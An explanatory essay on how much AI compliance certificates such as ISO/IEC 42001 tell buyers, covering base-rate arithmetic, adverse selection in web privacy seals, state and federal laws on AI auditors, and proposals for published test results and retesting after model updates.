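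The AI RMF would be harder to study because companies adopt different parts of it, and no certificate records when they do so. Researchers could instead test one subcategory at a time. For example, they could offer a random half of the suppliers help with evaluating bias under Measure 2.11, check which suppliers carried out the evaluation, and see whether the gaps between groups of applicants narrowed.

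## When does a claim of compliance carry information?

Until someone runs such a study, buyers have to decide for themselves how much weight to give a certificate. How much it deserves depends mainly on whether certificates are harder for unsafe suppliers to get than for safe ones.

### The arithmetic of a certificate

Suppose an employer wants to buy screening software from one of 1,000 suppliers, and 30% of them are unsafe, meaning that their software wrongly rejects far more applicants than the employer would tolerate. Suppose also that 90% of the safe suppliers and 70% of the unsafe ones get a certificate. Then 630 safe suppliers and 210 unsafe ones are certified, so 25% of certified suppliers are unsafe. Since 30% of all suppliers are unsafe, the certificate gives the employer very little information about whether a supplier is safe.

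If only 10% of unsafe suppliers can get the certificate, 30 of the 660 certified suppliers are unsafe, or about 4.5%.

| Safe suppliers with a certificate | Unsafe suppliers with a certificate | Share of certified suppliers that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 90% | 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 9% | 7% | 25% |
| 30% | 60% | 46% |

The value of a certificate depends on the ratio of the two pass rates. The odds that a supplier is unsafe start at 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 70/90 gives 1 to 3, which is the 25% probability above.

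A rigorous text doesn't guarantee a gap between the pass rates of safe and unsafe suppliers. The fourth row could describe a standard so demanding that hardly anyone meets it, yet its certificate carries no more information than the one in the second row. A long standard may let most unsafe suppliers through if auditors accept any well-written document, while a one-page standard with a hidden test may stop nearly all of them.

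The same arithmetic applies to claims that nobody checks. Any supplier can say it is "guided by" the AI RMF, so the employer should still assume a 30% chance that a supplier making this claim is unsafe.

The lack of a certificate can also be evidence. In the third row, 270 of the 340 uncertified suppliers, or 79%, are unsafe. But that figure applies only if every supplier that could get a certificate did so. ISO/IEC 42001 is new, and many well-run suppliers have probably not applied yet, so a missing certificate gives an employer only weak evidence that a supplier is unsafe.

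Nobody appears to have measured the two pass rates for ISO/IEC 42001.

### Signalling and adverse selection

Economists call a certificate a signal if buyers can use it to judge a quality they can't see. It works best when getting the certificate costs bad suppliers more than good ones.

Suppose a certificate brings in $200,000 of extra sales, and a safe supplier spends $50,000 on the audit and paperwork. If the auditor only reads documents, an unsafe supplier might spend $70,000 because it has to write more procedures from scratch, so both would apply. If the auditor also tests the software on job applications the supplier hasn't seen, the unsafe supplier might first have to spend $300,000 fixing its software. It would then either go without a certificate or make the software safe, and either would be better for the employer.

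Raising the audit fee for everyone doesn't have this effect. Both suppliers would still apply if the fee rose by $100,000, and neither would if it rose by $160,000.

A certificate can even be a bad sign, because dubious suppliers may want one more than suppliers that already have a good reputation. If the checks are weak, unsafe suppliers could be more likely than safe ones to hold a certificate, as in the last row of the table. This is a form of adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people or companies that the other side least wants to deal with.

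### A study of web privacy seals

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this pattern among websites with a seal from TRUSTe, which later settled with the FTC over skipped yearly checks. The study covered about half a million of the most popular websites and compared members of TRUSTe and a competing programme, BBBOnLine, with sites that had no seal.

Edelman judged which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems tested websites. The systems entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each program that a site offered, using a separate virtual computer for each, and scanned for spyware. Neither the certifiers nor most users had this information.

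| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for popularity and type, and when he compared only complex sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

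The BBBOnLine figures look much better but rest on only three untrustworthy sites, so the difference could be due to chance. Among complex sites alone, those with the BBBOnLine seal were slightly less trustworthy than those without it, though this could also be due to chance.

Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, but it had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. Careful checks may be hard to provide on a large scale.

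TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version of the study circulated, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both points could be true without contradicting Edelman. If untrustworthy sites are especially keen to apply, many could still be certified after 12% of applicants are turned away, and a site can improve and still be less trustworthy than average.

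A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules mostly covered privacy policies, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, so a site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users treat a seal as a general sign of good business practice. Buyers could make the same mistake with ISO/IEC 42001 by taking a certificate for a company's management as evidence that its software is accurate.

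If users learned to ignore a worthless seal, sites would eventually stop paying for it and it would disappear. Edelman suggested that TRUSTe's seal survived because some users learn slowly and others never learn. SiteAdvisor's later tests found none of TRUSTe's 28 members from January 1998 untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members from January 2006. This comparison assumes that the sites had not changed by the time they were tested. The early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit.

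The same could happen to ISO/IEC 42001. Early certificate holders include some of the best-known technology companies, which have the staff to run a serious management system. If less careful companies follow and certification bodies compete for their business, a certificate issued in 2030 could be weaker evidence than one issued in 2025. Corporate buyers are better equipped than ordinary web users to notice the change, but a purchasing department has little reason to look for it if it only needs to confirm that a supplier is certified.

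### Is AI compliance empty?

Critics can build a strong argument from four facts about AI standards and certificates:

1. The documents govern how an organisation works, not how well its AI performs.
2. The organisation sets its own limits on risk.
3. The organisation chooses and pays its auditor.
4. The AI can change after the audit.

An unsafe supplier could write the right documents, set a loose limit, hire a lenient auditor and later replace the model. If unsafe suppliers could do this as easily as safe ones, both would pass at the same rate, and the certificate would not help a buyer tell them apart.

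All four premises are largely true of ISO/IEC 42001. The first two also apply to the AI RMF, which has no certificates. But the conclusion follows only if the premises rule out any difference between safe and unsafe suppliers, and there is a reasonable reply to each premise.

A process standard creates records, assigns duties to named people, and gives courts and buyers something to enforce. If the screening company's procedure calls for a bias test before every release, an employer can write that procedure into its contract and ask for the reports. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late if nobody keeps records at the time. Records also make cheating harder and riskier, because a supplier that never ran its tests has to invent reports, and an employee may expose it.

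Process standards can also improve results. Certified safety management seems to have reduced injuries even though the standards set no limit on them. An assessor can also evaluate both process and results. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) assigns responsibilities for each stage of a system's life and rates both the process and the quality of what it produced.

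Tolerable risk varies too much between uses for one risk limit to suit them all. A supplier that writes down its own limit is partly bound by it, because an unsafe supplier must then either set a loose limit or break its own rule. This works well only if the buyer can see the limit. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a supplier to publish it, but a buyer can refuse to sign a contract unless the supplier discloses it.

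Even when the client pays, an auditor's reputation can be worth more than one client's fee. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. Payment by the client also doesn't fully explain the differences between privacy seals, since BBBOnLine and TRUSTe charged similar fees, up to $7,000 and $7,999 a year. How carefully each checked its applicants probably mattered more. Still, this is the weakest of the four replies, because the Gujarat trial found widespread false reporting by auditors whom the factories had chosen and paid.

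A management-system certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, covers a company's processes. That makes it weak evidence about a product, but it should stay accurate longer than a test result. If the screening company replaces its model in March, an employer can learn little about the new model from February's error rate. But if auditors found in February that the company tests every new model before release, it probably still does so in March.

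The argument therefore gives buyers good reason not to accept a certificate in place of test results. It isn't a reason to ignore the certificate, because a supplier that keeps no records and has never audited itself would have to do real work, or commit fraud, to get one. It is not known how many unsafe suppliers this deters.

### Accrediting AI auditors

Reformers want to make audits harder for unsafe suppliers to pass, and several of their proposals became law in 2026. In September, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

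One law creates a public registry of auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a client during an audit, and must sign a statement that they followed the law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

The other law requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risks. No company has to hire one. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. Such an audit may therefore help a defendant, much as following a voluntary standard already does.

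Illinois went further by making some audits compulsory. From 2028, companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have demonstrated competence. A column in CPA Practice Advisor, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), objected that the law describes "a profession that does not exist".

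Outside evaluators are in short supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced models. *Going pro* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) describes the wider field of AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and a body to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. An AI version could have a second auditor repeat some audits and could withdraw accreditation. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in the market for AI evaluation growing.

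Repeating audits would probably do more than a registry, because it would show whether auditors are passing companies they should fail. A registry makes auditors easier to find and punish, but it doesn't make them competent.

California's agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the registry, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $50,000 a year. Auditors would pass that cost on to their clients, and small specialist firms might not register.

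### Letting someone else choose the auditor

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for having a third party assign and pay auditors, but lawmakers have not adopted that arrangement. California lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Illinois has the developer hire its own auditor.

So would the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026. It would have the Commerce Department license IVOs and require GAO to report every year on how independent they are of the AI industry (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), which was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill would also stop states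 from imposing their own audit requirements on developers of the most advanced models, so Illinois's rule might not last.

Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of funding for auditors, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The paper recommends research on these options without choosing one.

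An industry levy doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the industry also controls the body that spends the money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises this concern about proposals modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

The small number of leading developers also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. If an AI auditor worked only for six leading developers and earned the same from each, each would provide about 17% of its fees. An auditor could get below the threshold by also taking on ordinary companies, such as suppliers of screening software.

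Random assignment need not add much to the cost of an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Auditing a small team that develops AI takes about five auditor days. Rechecking a fifth of the work, the same share of readings that the Gujarat researchers rechecked, would add about one day, plus the cost of running the scheme. Companies could still refuse to take part, because certification is voluntary.

### Publishing test results

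A certificate shows only that a supplier passed, not by how much. Certifiers may prefer this. Edelman cites a theoretical result that, under general conditions, a certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

The employer learns much more from a published error rate. If one supplier wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants and another 12%, the employer can choose between them without knowing whether either has a certificate. Both figures must come from the same test or from comparable tests.

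Brundage and colleagues want every audit to produce a public summary of what the auditor covered and concluded. They also want the summary to state one of four "assurance levels", which show how far the auditor relied on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. The two highest levels, including one at which the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

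The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a yearly audit report, with confidential details removed, on whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Such a report could show perfect compliance with a weak framework. For the very largest developers, an IVO would also judge whether the framework was adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, regards this distinction between compliance and adequacy as one of the bill's strengths.

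Posting a report costs almost nothing, but a supplier that posts a bad result could lose customers or face a lawsuit. When publication is voluntary, suppliers therefore publish mostly good results, as New York's experience with hiring software suggests. Requiring every supplier to publish the same figures would remove this bias, provided that suppliers can't decide for themselves whether the rule applies to them. Testers would publish the scores but keep the questions secret.

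### Setting numerical limits

A numerical limit could make safe models far more likely to pass than unsafe ones. Suppose a safe model for handling disability claims delays 3% of strong claims and an unsafe one delays 12%. Independent testers run each model on 200 strong claims that the supplier has never seen, and fail any model that delays more than 12 of them (6%). About 99% of safe models would pass, but only about 0.4% of unsafe ones would. If 30% of all models were unsafe before the test, fewer than 1% of the models that passed would be unsafe.

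Real suppliers don't fall neatly into two groups. A model that delays 8% of strong claims would pass this test about 18% of the time, and catching it more reliably would require a larger test. The result also gives no information about harms that the test doesn't measure.

Few recent proposals include such a number, though NIST could set one under Senator Cantwell's plan. The criterion in the FRONTIER Act is instead whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two IVOs could examine the same evidence and disagree about that.

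For catastrophic risks, vagueness may be unavoidable for now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a blueprint for federal rules relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously difficult to build. Counting wrongly delayed benefit claims is much easier than estimating the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, so legislators could start with ordinary uses such as benefits and hiring.

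Most of the work would be preparing the cases. In the earlier test, a quarter of the claims were strong, so finding 200 strong ones would mean judging about 800. At half an hour each, this would take one experienced examiner 400 hours, or about ten weeks. A national benefits agency could spare that time, and several agencies could share the cases if privacy law allowed it.

Brundage and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, people's tendency to work towards a measure at the expense of its purpose. A limit on delayed claims would therefore also need a limit on the size of the fast track.

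### Testing again after an update

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to list the model version and settings it depends on, and to expire automatically when these change significantly. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and would do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the system's daily behaviour.

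The main difficulty is deciding which changes are important. Replacing the model inside the screening software is clearly important, unlike correcting a spelling mistake on its login page. A small change to the model's instructions is harder to judge, because it could leave most results the same but still affect applicants with unusual careers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new review. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to define a "substantial" change to a frontier model, but the definition wouldn't cover screening software unless the software was built into such a model.

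Repeating the whole five-day audit for every version would be wasteful. If the screening company releases 12 versions a year, the audits would take 60 auditor days. An automated test on hidden job applications takes much less work to repeat once someone has built it, so it could run on every version and avoid most arguments about which changes require retesting. The testers would need to replace some of the applications regularly, because a supplier that sees its score after every release can gradually learn what raises it.
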